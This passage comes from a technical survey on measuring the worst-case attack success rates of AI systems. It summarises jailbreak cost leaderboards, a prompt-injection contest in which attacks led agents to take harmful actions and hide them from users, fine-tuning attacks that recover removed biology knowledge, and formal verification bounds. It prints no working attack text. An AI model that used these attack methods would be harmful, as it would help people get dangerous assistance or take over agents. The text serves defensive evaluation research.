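If 10,000 attempts on a request all fail, its p is probably below about 0.03%, but nobody knows how far below. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Biroli's fit keeps these requests and uses only the upper limit they place on p. Dropping the hardest requests would have overstated the vulnerability of Llama 3.1 8B, putting the typical success rate per attempt at about 13% instead of 6%.

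This evidence is limited because Biroli tested small models, not the large commercial ones that Hughes and colleagues attacked. A human check of one model's responses also found that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful. But the exponent also drifted under a stricter judge, 79% of whose flags were correct, so false successes probably did not cause the drift.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Hughes and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's ASR seemed to rise faster than a power law predicts, and their forecasts were too low where the final ASR was high. Both observations are consistent with a rising exponent. A power law is therefore a reasonable guide for a tenfold increase in budget, but a poor one for much larger increases.

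A power law fitted to results at a small budget understates the ASR at a larger budget if the exponent rises, and overstates it if the attack can never break some cases. The extrapolated ASR is therefore only an estimate, but the ASR measured at the small budget remains a valid lower bound for the larger one.

### Counting computation instead of attempts

Attempts are a poor unit for comparing attacks because they require different amounts of computation. At each step, GCG, the gradient attack described earlier, may run the model on more than a hundred candidate strings, whereas a template attack sends one prompt. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts arithmetic operations instead. It estimates that a model with P parameters uses about 2PL operations to process L tokens, and it includes the operations used to compute gradients and run the attacking model and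 the judge.

They then plot the ASR against the average computation spent so far, which gives a risk-compute curve. One summary of the curve is the computation at which the ASR first reaches 50%. For three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, in trillions of operations, the results were:

| Parameters | Templates: computation to 50% | Templates: ASR after 10 steps | GCG: computation to 50% | GCG: ASR after 10 steps |
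|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 13.4 | 98% | 173.7 | 81% |
| 7 billion | 22.8 | 94% | 399.7 | 73% |

After 10 steps, the templates succeed almost as often on the largest model as on the smallest. The computation column shows that they need nearly three times as much computation on the largest model to reach 50% success, while GCG needs 20 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against GCG and poorly against templates. However, much of the 20-fold increase comes from running a model about 14 times as large, and someone who attacks through a commercial service may not pay directly for that extra computation.

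A curve can also show that extra computation has stopped helping. When the researchers optimised GCG strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, success rose quickly and then flattened at about 15%. Further optimisation on the Qwen2.5 model would probably not have helped much, but a different attack might have.

Where an attack never reached 50%, Ehghaghi and colleagues record the required computation as infinite. This too is a censored observation, because no attack ran for more than 10 steps. An infinite entry for GCG means that it did not reach 50% within a fiftieth of the 500 steps assumed in Nasr and colleagues' count, given earlier. Ehghaghi and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which they expect would lower the measured computation.

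### Attempts in an open contest

In the prompt-injection contest that CAISI helped to analyse, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). A successful attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide this from the user in its final reply. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

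If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker would need 139 of them for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once against the strongest model, and 8 against the weakest. Neither condition held, because participants revised their text after reading each response, chose which scenarios to attack, and differed so much in skill that a few people probably had a large influence on the results.

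An average over everyone's attempts is also much lower than the success rate of a good attack. The organisers later reran a sample of the successful texts on every model. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that texts that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in a straight line as attempts accumulated, and Dziemian writes that there was "no sign of a plateau". Attackers did not run out of successful texts, but they may not have kept finding new weaknesses. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so small variations on one successful text could have kept the line rising. Unlike the number of successes, the share of scenarios with at least one success must level off, at 100% or below.

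Dziemian argues that even a 0.5% success rate is serious because a deployed agent may read thousands of outside messages a day. Most of those messages are harmless, however, so the risk depends on how many contain an attack. An outsider who could plant 1,000 messages, each with a 0.5% chance of success, would expect about five successes.

Attackers in the contest saw the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew the exact action to trigger, advantages they would often lack in practice. But each attack had only one turn, so they could not escalate over a longer exchange. The 2025 models in these results are no longer current, and the organisers have run the contest again several times, up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

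### What it costs to break a model

FAR.AI's security leaderboard expresses the budget in dollars. FAR.AI's toolkit for recombining known jailbreaks has 67 building blocks and can produce more than 100 million variants (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). In July 2026, FAR.AI tested 1,000 random variants and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

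A variant had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others, before it was tested on the full set of 72. FAR.AI called a variant a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average spending per random jailbreak found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
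| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The dollar figures divide total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. Since an attacker may need only one, Timm and colleagues also estimate the expected cost of finding the first:

$$\text{cost} \approx \bar{c} \times m \times \frac{V}{W}$$

Here c̄ is the price of one attempt, m is the average number of attempts per variant, V is the number of variants tested, and W is the expected number that pass. A further factor adjusts for successful variants that are near-copies of one another. By this measure, a jailbreak for one domain costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no jailbreaks on either model.

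A successful attack gives only an upper limit on the price, just as it gives only an upper limit on the smallest change that fools an image classifier. The expert's choices raised the share of variants that worked on Grok from 6% to 77%. But the price figures leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit, so Timm and colleagues offer them as a comparison between models, not as a market price for attackers who lack the toolkit.

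### What "held" means

W is zero for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the formula would divide by zero. Timm and colleagues therefore replace W with about 3, using the rule of three, and report a cost above $14,200. They describe this as 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost at least that much.

The confidence applies to an attacker who searches the same pool at random. If the 1,000 variants were a fair sample, finding no successes among them means that fewer than about 0.3% of the pool are universal jailbreaks. A pool of 100 million could therefore still contain up to about 300,000. The $14,200 figure also depends on how long FAR.AI searched. Under the formula, testing ten times as many variants without success would raise the figure about tenfold, even though the model would be no safer.

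The threat could also exceed the measured bound because of how success is defined and judged. A variant that worked on 70% of requests would not count as universal, though it could be very useful to a criminal. In a sample labelled by people, the automated judge missed 24% of real successes and wrongly counted 2% of failures as successes. If those rates applied to every variant, a variant would need to succeed on about 98% of requests to be recorded as succeeding on 75%.

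The judge missed 33% in biology. If those misses had been spread evenly, no variant could have passed, but ten expert variants did pass on the older Grok 4.3, so the misses must have been uneven. Even so, the absence of biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence than it appears.

FAR.AI also excluded attacks that search by repeatedly querying the target, because they cost too much to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues say these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop improving. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health". An attacker with $14,200 to spend on Claude Fable 5 would have good reason to try a query-based attack.

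### Which adversaries a budgeted result covers

A result obtained with a given budget is a lower bound for every adversary with at least that budget, provided the budget counts everything the attack used. An attack that makes 100 queries and consults a judge after each one gives no bound for an adversary who can make 100 queries but cannot see the answers. Similarly, CAISI's 80% figure does not apply to an attacker who gets only one attempt.

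A single-attempt ASR is still a valid lower bound for an adversary who can retry, but it can understate what that adversary can achieve. In the example where p is 1%, the single-attempt ASR is 1%, while the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. To match such an adversary, the tester has to allow the same number of attempts and let the attack change between them.

Retries against a live service may carry a penalty. Suppose each failed attempt leads to a permanent ban with probability d. An attacker who continues until success or a ban then succeeds with probability

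$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and there are no bans, the attacker eventually succeeds. If one failure in 100 leads to a ban, the chance of succeeding before being banned is about 50%. If one in ten does, the chance falls to about 9%, however much money the attacker has left. An attacker who can open ten new accounts, with the same 9% chance on each, has about a 62% chance of succeeding on at least one.

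## Upper bounds from proofs and from stronger access

Better attacks and bigger budgets can only raise the lower bound, so a tester who wants to measure how far the worst case lies above it also needs an upper bound. A mathematical proof can provide one for some image classifiers, but testers of language models mostly have to rely on weaker substitutes.

### Bracketing the worst case

A certificate is a proof that no attack in a given set can succeed on a given input. Suppose an attack breaks 45 of 100 test images and a verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, certifies 40 of the others. Nobody knows whether the remaining 15 are vulnerable. If all of them are safe, the worst-case attack success rate (ASR) is 45%, and if all of them are vulnerable, it is 60%. In general, if an attack breaks a share B of the inputs and certificates cover a share C, then

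$$B \le ASR^{*} \le 1 - C.$$

The gap between the measured and worst-case ASR is therefore at most 15 percentage points. A better attack can raise the lower bound, and a better verifier can reduce the upper bound. If the attack breaks any image that the verifier certified, one of the two programs has a bug.

The range from 45% to 60% is exact for these 100 images. If they are a random sample and the claim is about new images, allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence for each end widens the range to about 36% to 68%.

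The lower and upper bounds must also refer to the same threat model. If the certificates cover changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, they don't limit the threat from an attacker who draws a line across the picture.

### Exact verification

To certify an image, a verifier has to prove that no permitted change causes a misclassification. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) turns this into a problem that standard optimisation software can solve. The solver searches for an image x′ within the cap that gives some wrong label a higher score than the correct one. It either finds such an image, which is an adversarial example, or proves that none exists.

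Most of a typical image classifier consists of weighted sums, which such software handles easily. The difficulty comes from its ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so that y = max(x, 0). If the input x to a unit must lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, Tjeng and colleagues describe the unit with a switch a and four inequalities:

$$y \ge x,\quad y \ge 0,\quad y \le u\,a,\quad y \le x - l(1-a),\quad a \in \{0,1\}$$

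When a is 0, the second and third inequalities force y to be 0. When a is 1, the first and fourth force y to equal x. The inequalities therefore reproduce the unit exactly.

Each switch doubles the number of combinations the solver may have to check, so 300 switches could in principle mean 2³⁰⁰ cases. But many units need no switch, because their input stays positive or stays negative under every permitted change. In one network with 48,064 units, only about 312 per image needed one. Verification time depends more on the number of switches than on the size of the network. Of two networks with 4,804 units each, one trained for provable robustness needed 121 switches per image and took 3.5 seconds on average, while the other needed 546 and took 136 seconds.

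The results include some of the few direct measurements of the gap. The table compares the error found by projected gradient descent (PGD) with the range the solver proved. All errors include images that the network misclassifies without an attack.

| Training method | Images and cap per pixel | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Proven worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-programming bound | MNIST, 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
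| Adversarial training | MNIST, 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% to 7.21% |
| Semidefinite bound | MNIST, 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36% to 30.81% |
| Linear-programming bound | MNIST, 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |
| Linear-programming bound | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% to 77.60% |

Where the table gives a single value, the solver reached a definite answer for every image. In the fourth row, PGD succeeded on about 18% of the images that the network had labelled correctly, but the worst-case ASR was about 31%, so PGD missed more than two in five of the vulnerable images. In the first row it missed very few. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD missed a larger share of images at larger caps, and was far more likely to miss an image whose smallest harmful change was close to the cap.

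The table gives a range where the solver did not finish some images within the 20 minutes that Tjeng and colleagues allowed for each. In the third row, the proof establishes only that the true error is between 14% and 31%. The attack's figure of 11.51% is below that entire range.

For two of the networks, checking the full set of test images took about ten hours on eight processors, roughly as long as training each network on a single graphics chip. That is a modest amount of computing time, but provable robustness can also reduce accuracy. The solver timed out on only 0.31% of images for the CIFAR-10 network in the last row, which has 107,496 units, but that network labels only 27% of images correctly even without an attack.

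### How close a standard attack came to the optimum

A verifier can also find the smallest change that fools a model. It starts with an adversarial example from an ordinary attack, checks whether there is one within half that distance, and keeps halving the interval that contains the smallest distance. When the interval is short enough, the closest example found is provably within the chosen precision of the minimum.

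Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used this method to evaluate the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong gradient-based search. They tried to make a network misclassify each of ten handwritten digits as each of the nine other digits, giving 90 cases. The network had fewer than 100 hidden units, and they tested one version with ordinary training and one with adversarial training.

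| Network and distance measure | Cases the verifier finished | Average change, attack | Average change, proven smallest | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, largest pixel change | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, largest pixel change | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, sum of pixel changes | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The conclusions leave out the fourth combination because only six of its cases finished. The attack did well on average, but in many cases the smallest adversarial change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one it had found. Gradient search had moved towards a nearby solution and missed a better one elsewhere. Starting from random points nearby did not help much. Starting with a small step towards the best solution did help, but a tester can take that step only after the verifier has found that solution.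 When the attack did badly on a digit for one target label, it often did badly for others, so trying more targets would not have reliably fixed the problem.

The loss in ASR from a 10% excess in distance depends on how many images have a smallest harmful change just below the cap. At a cap of 0.2, an attack with that excess fails on images whose smallest harmful change is between about 0.18 and 0.2. The measured ASR is nearly right if few images fall in that range and far too low if many do.

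In the same experiment, adversarial training raised the smallest harmful change from 0.039 to 0.165 on average, a factor of 4.2, across the 35 cases that finished for both versions of the network. Attacks alone could not have established this gain, and no future attack can reverse it, because the result does not depend on any attack. But the experiment covered only one tiny network and a few digits, so it is weak evidence about the size of the gain in large models.

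### Relaxed verification and its current reach

Exact verification is slow because each switch must be either 0 or 1. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) notes that an early exact method could take a few hours to check a single input on a network with 300 hidden units. Relaxed verification saves time by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1.

For a unit whose input lies between −2 and 3, an input of 0 gives a true output of 0, but with a = 0.4 the relaxed inequalities allow any output up to 1.2. The relaxed network can therefore produce every output the real one can, and some that the real one cannot. If the relaxed network never scores a wrong label above the correct one, the real network is safe. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the real network may never do so.

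Small errors of this kind add up from layer to layer. For the small networks that Tjeng and colleagues compared, the best relaxed method certified less than half the true distance when the perturbation was capped per pixel. A network robust up to 0.1 would have been certified only up to about 0.05. Relaxed certificates are much tighter for networks trained to do well under the same relaxation, so the quality of the upper bound depends on how the developer trained the network.

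Current tools combine the two methods by starting with a fast relaxation and, where it fails, splitting the problem into cases and trying again. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition, works this way and runs on graphics chips. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams submitted tools and the organisers set 25 groups of problems. Some involve CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two collections of small colour photographs, and one uses VGG-16, a large image classifier. A network's inclusion does not mean that the tools could prove much about it. Each group had a total time limit of six hours, which averages 3.6 minutes per problem for a group of 100. The organisers still call neural network verification an open problem.

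The scoring rules show how much a tester has to trust the verifier. A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. When tools disagreed, the organisers required the tool that claimed a failure to produce an input that caused it, then ran that input through the network. Checking an attack takes one run of the model, but there is no equally quick test for a claimed proof. Rounding in computer arithmetic can also invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic, and one of the competing tools, PyRAT, accounts for this.

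### Randomised smoothing

Another kind of certificate needs no knowledge of the network's structure. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies every copy, and returns the most common label. This procedure defines a new, smoothed classifier whose output changes only gradually as the image changes, because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) is the standard reference for the version with Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ at every pixel. Let p<sub>A</sub> be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and p<sub>B</sub> the probability of the next most common one. The smoothed classifier then returns the same label for every image within the distance

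$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Since p<sub>B</sub> can be at most 1 − p<sub>A</sub>, testers often use the simpler radius σΦ⁻¹(p<sub>A</sub>).

The simpler formula comes from the worst possible underlying classifier. Among all classifiers that give label A to a share p<sub>A</sub> of the noisy copies, the one an adversary would like best has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction in which the image moves. After a move of length r, the share of copies with label A has fallen to

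$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half until r reaches σΦ⁻¹(p<sub>A</sub>). With σ = 0.5 and 99% of copies labelled A, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The guarantee holds for every underlying classifier, however large or poorly understood, and masked gradients cannot affect it. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the idea in a general form that doesn't require Gaussian noise or continuous data, and applies it to an adversary who changes the labels of training examples.

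The method takes a lot of computation because the tester has to estimate p<sub>A</sub> from samples. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get label A, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that p<sub>A</sub> exceeds about 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, here 0.1%.

More noise extends the certificate but makes images harder to recognise. The usual CIFAR-10 cap of 8/255 per pixel value allows a total distance of up to 1.74, since an image has 3,072 pixel values. To certify that distance with σ at 0.5, the classifier would have to label over 99.97% of noisy copies correctly, despite noise with a standard deviation of half the full brightness range. An image with a smaller certified radius may still be robust at that distance. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so it gives no guarantee for the original network deployed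 without the noise.

### CLEVER, an estimate of a bound

Some researchers have tried to avoid the cost of a proof by estimating what it would show. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from a genuine theorem. Let f<sub>c</sub> be the score of the predicted label, f<sub>j</sub> the score of another label, and L<sub>j</sub> the steepest rate at which the difference between them can change near the image x. No change smaller than

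$$\beta = \min_{j \ne c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{L_j}$$

can alter the label. If the predicted label leads by 2 points and the lead can shrink by at most 10 points per unit of distance, an adversary has to move the image by at least 0.2.

Finding the steepest rate in a large network is about as hard as the original problem. The CLEVER score therefore measures the gradient at many random points near the image, takes the largest value in each batch, and estimates the steepest rate using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the sample misses the steepest places, the estimate of L<sub>j</sub> may be too low. The estimated safe distance is then too large, and adversarial examples may exist within it.

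Goodfellow objected to CLEVER on the grounds that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels before passing the image to an undefended network. The rounding hardly affects the network's behavior, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. CLEVER therefore gives a high score for robustness, which it estimates from gradients, to a network that has none. The same gradient masking defeats attacks, so the score fails in the cases where a tester most needs a check on the attack.

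Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They replaced the rounding step with a smooth stand-in when calculating gradients, as attackers do, and tested a large ImageNet network on 100 images. For the label closest to the predicted one, the average score was 0.142 without a masking step, 0.102 with reduced colour depth and 0.115 with JPEG compression. The masking steps no longer raised the score, and Weng and colleagues concluded that Goodfellow's concerns "can be safely eliminated".

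That conclusion goes too far, because Goodfellow had already accepted that a tester who knows about the rounding can work around it. He worried about masking that nobody notices, for instance from numerical error, since CLEVER can fail without any sign of it. The repaired score is also still an estimate from random samples.

Later measurements support him even for networks without deliberate masking. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, compared CLEVER scores with the distances of adversarial examples that attacks had already found. A true lower bound can never exceed such a distance. On 500 CIFAR-10 images and an ordinary network, the CLEVER score exceeded it for 37% of images with few samples, and still for 15% with the large sample that CLEVER's inventors recommend, which took 18.6 hours to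 run. For a network trained with random noise and other alterations, the average "lower bound" on the largest pixel change was 0.0128, higher than the average of 0.0102 for the examples found.

These error rates are lower bounds because the attacks may not have found the closest adversarial examples. CLEVER may therefore also have been wrong on images where the attacks exposed no error. The score may still be useful for rough comparison, but a range with CLEVER as its upper end does not reliably contain the worst case.

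### Testing language models under stronger access

Proofs of this kind are hard to apply to chatbots. Some verifiers can handle transformer layers, the building blocks of language models, but a certificate needs an exact mathematical statement of failure. "The model gives dangerous help" is not exact in the way that "a wrong label scores highest" is. Prompts also vary in meaning and length, which is unlike changing each pixel by at most a small amount.

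Che and colleagues give the tester more access than the adversary will have, an idea they borrow from engineers, who test structures under heavier loads than they will carry in use. An outsider can change only the prompt, but the tester may also alter the model's weights or its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Che and colleagues call this model tampering.

Che and colleagues applied eight published methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model. They saved eight versions from each method and added one released by other researchers, for a total of 65 models. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing gives about 25% accuracy. They then subjected each model to five attacks on its input and six forms of tampering: changes to the embedded prompt, changes to a later layer, deletion of some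 weights, and three kinds of fine-tuning (brief further training).

The table gives the accuracy of the unmodified model and of the best version from four of the methods.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The better of the two kinds of fine-tuning that used biology texts matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues then tried an input attack from the UK AI Security Institute that the researchers running the defences had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

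Fine-tuning seems to have uncovered knowledge that the models still had, since a single training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The fine-tuning attacks also took little compute, needing at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes by the paper's count, compared with thousands of forward passes for the gradient-guided input attacks.

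It is tempting to treat the fine-tuning result as an upper bound on what any prompt could achieve, but the logic does not support this. Someone who may change the weights can also leave them alone, so the worst case under tampering, ASR*(tampering), is at least as high as the worst case for prompts, ASR*(prompts). A particular fine-tuning attack b gives only a lower bound on the worst case under tampering:

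$$ASR^{*}(\text{prompts}) \le ASR^{*}(\text{tampering}), \qquad ASR(b) \le ASR^{*}(\text{tampering})$$

Whether ASR(b) is above ASR*(prompts) has to be measured, because the two inequalities do not imply it. The unmodified model in the table is a counterexample, since the best prompt reached 75% and the best tampering attack only 71%.

The regularity is also less broad than it appears from the count of 64 out of 65. All the models come from one base model, and the eight versions from each method are stages of a single training run, so the models are far from independent. The comparison is also with the best of five known input attacks, not the best possible one. One new attack lowered the count from 64 to 60, and others could lower it further. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the input attacks in a separate experiment, which is encouraging, but that experiment covered only nine models, eight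 trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them.

In the paper's results, fine-tuning usually overestimates a model's vulnerability to unseen input attacks and so underestimates its robustness, which makes the estimate conservative for a claim that the model is safe. The introduction could mislead readers because it describes fine-tuning as a way to "conservatively over-estimate" robustness to these attacks, which reverses the direction.

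This caution causes false alarms. For seven of the eight methods, tampering brought accuracy to between 57% and 71%, so a tester who required resistance to fine-tuning would reject nearly all of them, including RR, on which the five input attacks gained only two points. The exception was TAR, but its resistance is less impressive because the model often had difficulty producing fluent text. If fine-tuning fails on an otherwise capable model, that is fairly good evidence that prompts will fail too, but a successful fine-tuning attack tells the tester little about prompts.

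Developers could also weaken the test by training models to resist the fine-tuning attacks it uses. The tampering score would then fall, but the model might not be any safer against prompts, as happens with defences fitted to known jailbreaks. The test also requires access to the weights, which for a closed model usually means the developer's cooperation. If anyone can download the model, real adversaries can fine-tune it, so the success rate of fine-tuning is an ordinary lower bound on the threat.

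### Guarantees from the design of an agent

For prompt injection, a proof can be about the software around the model instead of the model. This makes it easier to define the failure that the proof must rule out. For example, "the agent sends an email that the user did not ask for" describes a tool call, which ordinary software can check.

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) propose a design of this kind, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts items such as names and dates, but it cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each item came from, and checks that origin against a security policy before every tool call. The tester can assume that planted text completely controls the second model and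 still conclude that the text cannot add a step to the program.

For attacks that need an extra step, the worst-case ASR is therefore zero, whatever the attacker's skill or budget. This assumes that the software has no bugs and that the user's request is trustworthy, but it does not require either model to be robust.

The guarantee does not cover every attack. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email. The program reads the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. Planted text cannot make the agent forward the user's other emails, but it can supply a false account number. A policy that allows payments only to approved accounts would stop this, but someone has to write it, and it may block legitimate payments or require the user to confirm them. Planted text can also make a summary false without causing any tool call. The design also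 does not prevent jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

A developer who lets the agent change its plan after reading untrusted material, as some tasks require, gives up the guarantee for those tasks.

A tester can combine such a guarantee with attacks, using the same arithmetic as for images. Suppose a test has 100 attack goals, one per case. The design rules out 70 of them, and the strongest available attack achieves 12 of the other 30. The worst-case ASR on this test is between 12% and 30%. A stronger attack could raise the lower bound, while reducing the upper bound would require a stricter policy or a further proof.

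## Ranking systems by the same baseline attacks

Most published tests give only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate, yet readers use them to choose between systems. Running the same attacks on two systems doesn't reliably show which is safer, because a fixed attack can come close to the worst case for one system and fall far short of it for the other. A system against which the attacks succeed in 5% of cases may therefore have a higher worst-case rate than one against which they succeed in 20%.

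### Why two lower bounds do not order two systems

Suppose the worst-case attack success rate (ASR) of system 1 lies between L₁ and U₁, and that of system 2 between L₂ and U₂. The difference between them then satisfies

$$L_1 - U_2 \;\le\; ASR^{*}_1 - ASR^{*}_2 \;\le\; U_1 - L_2.$$

With baseline results of L₁ = 5% and L₂ = 20%, and no upper bounds below 100%, the difference (system 1 minus system 2) can be anything from −95 to +80 percentage points, so system 1 might be far safer or far more vulnerable than system 2. The tester can be sure that system 1 is safer only if its upper bound, U₁, is below L₂.

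Writing each worst-case rate as the measured rate plus a gap G shows what a ranking assumes:

$$ASR^{*}_1 - ASR^{*}_2 = (L_1 - L_2) + (G_1 - G_2)$$

In the example, system 1 is safer as long as its gap exceeds system 2's by less than 15 points. Even large gaps therefore don't change the ranking if they are similar. They are unlikely to be similar if only one developer has trained its model on the attacks in the test.

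The same arithmetic applies to the claim that a defence "reduced ASR from 80% to 5%", which is a 75-point reduction for one attack. The worst-case ASR is between 80% and 100% without the defence and between 5% and 100% with it. The defence could therefore have lowered the worst case by as much as 95 points or raised it by as much as 20.

Some designs rule out the negative part of this range. A filter that can only block a model's responses cannot raise the worst-case ASR, because any attack that gets past both the model and the filter would also have succeeded against the model alone. The reduction is therefore between 0 and 95 points. Retraining a model can still make the reduction negative, because it can create weaknesses that the original did not have.

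### Cisco's comparison of 15 closed models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report for the networking company Cisco, compared 15 models that outsiders can use only through their developers' services. Each model received 2,006 single-turn (one-message) attacks. The models also received 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, in which the attacker could respond to a refusal by rephrasing, adopting a persona or escalating gradually.

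The two tests ranked the models differently. The table gives nine of the 15, ordered by their single-turn rates.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
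| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had almost the same single-turn rate, but their multi-turn rates differed by 80 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had about half Nova 2 Lite's single-turn rate and more than nine times its multi-turn rate. A buyer who compared systems on only one of these rates could easily choose one that does worse on the other.

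Smaller differences are less reliable. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15, but with an average of 466 attacks per model, its lead of about three points over Claude Opus 4.5 could be due to chance. Another five models are within two points of each other, between 12% and 14%. The uncertainty is probably larger than the usual formula gives, because each conversation contained about five attacks on average, and attacks in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent.

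### When the richer attack scores lower

An attacker who can hold a conversation can also send one message and stop, so for the same set of goals, the worst-case attack success rate cannot be lower for multi-turn attacks than for single-turn attacks. But the measured multi-turn rates for all three Nova models were 26 to 35 points lower than their single-turn rates.

One possible explanation is that the multi-turn attack did not include the simpler one. An attacker who begins with small talk and escalates slowly may never send the blunt message that would have worked at once. A tester can prevent this by using the single-turn prompts as opening messages and counting a goal as achieved if either method succeeds.

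The test prompts may also differ, since the two tests did not share a matched list of goals and Cisco's researchers deliberately included prompts with high success rates. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice were the weakest content types in the single-turn test, while the multi-turn categories included murder, bomb threats and illegal forestry. A model could resist the multi-turn categories better without being more robust in conversation.

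The success rate also depends on the unit counted. Conley and Chang report the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations with at least one success. If Nova 2 Lite's conversations also contained 4.8 attacks on average, its 7.9% rate could mean that between about 8% and 38% of conversations had a successful attack, depending on how the successes clustered.

Conley and Chang describe Nova 2 Lite as a case where weakness to single messages "does not translate into iterative exposure". This is too generous, since an attacker in a conversation can send any of the single-message prompts that worked. If both tests had covered the same goals, the higher of a model's two attack success rates would be a lower bound on the success rate of an attacker who can converse. Ranking the models by that figure moves Nova 2 Lite from first place to tenth, behind all the Claude and GPT models.

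Testers need both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Real attackers often persist after a refusal, and Chang, quoted in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, argues that single-turn scores describe "scenarios that attackers don't use". But some attackers succeed with one message, and FAR.AI broke DeepSeek's model with a single-message public jailbreak copied from social media.

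### The MLCommons benchmark

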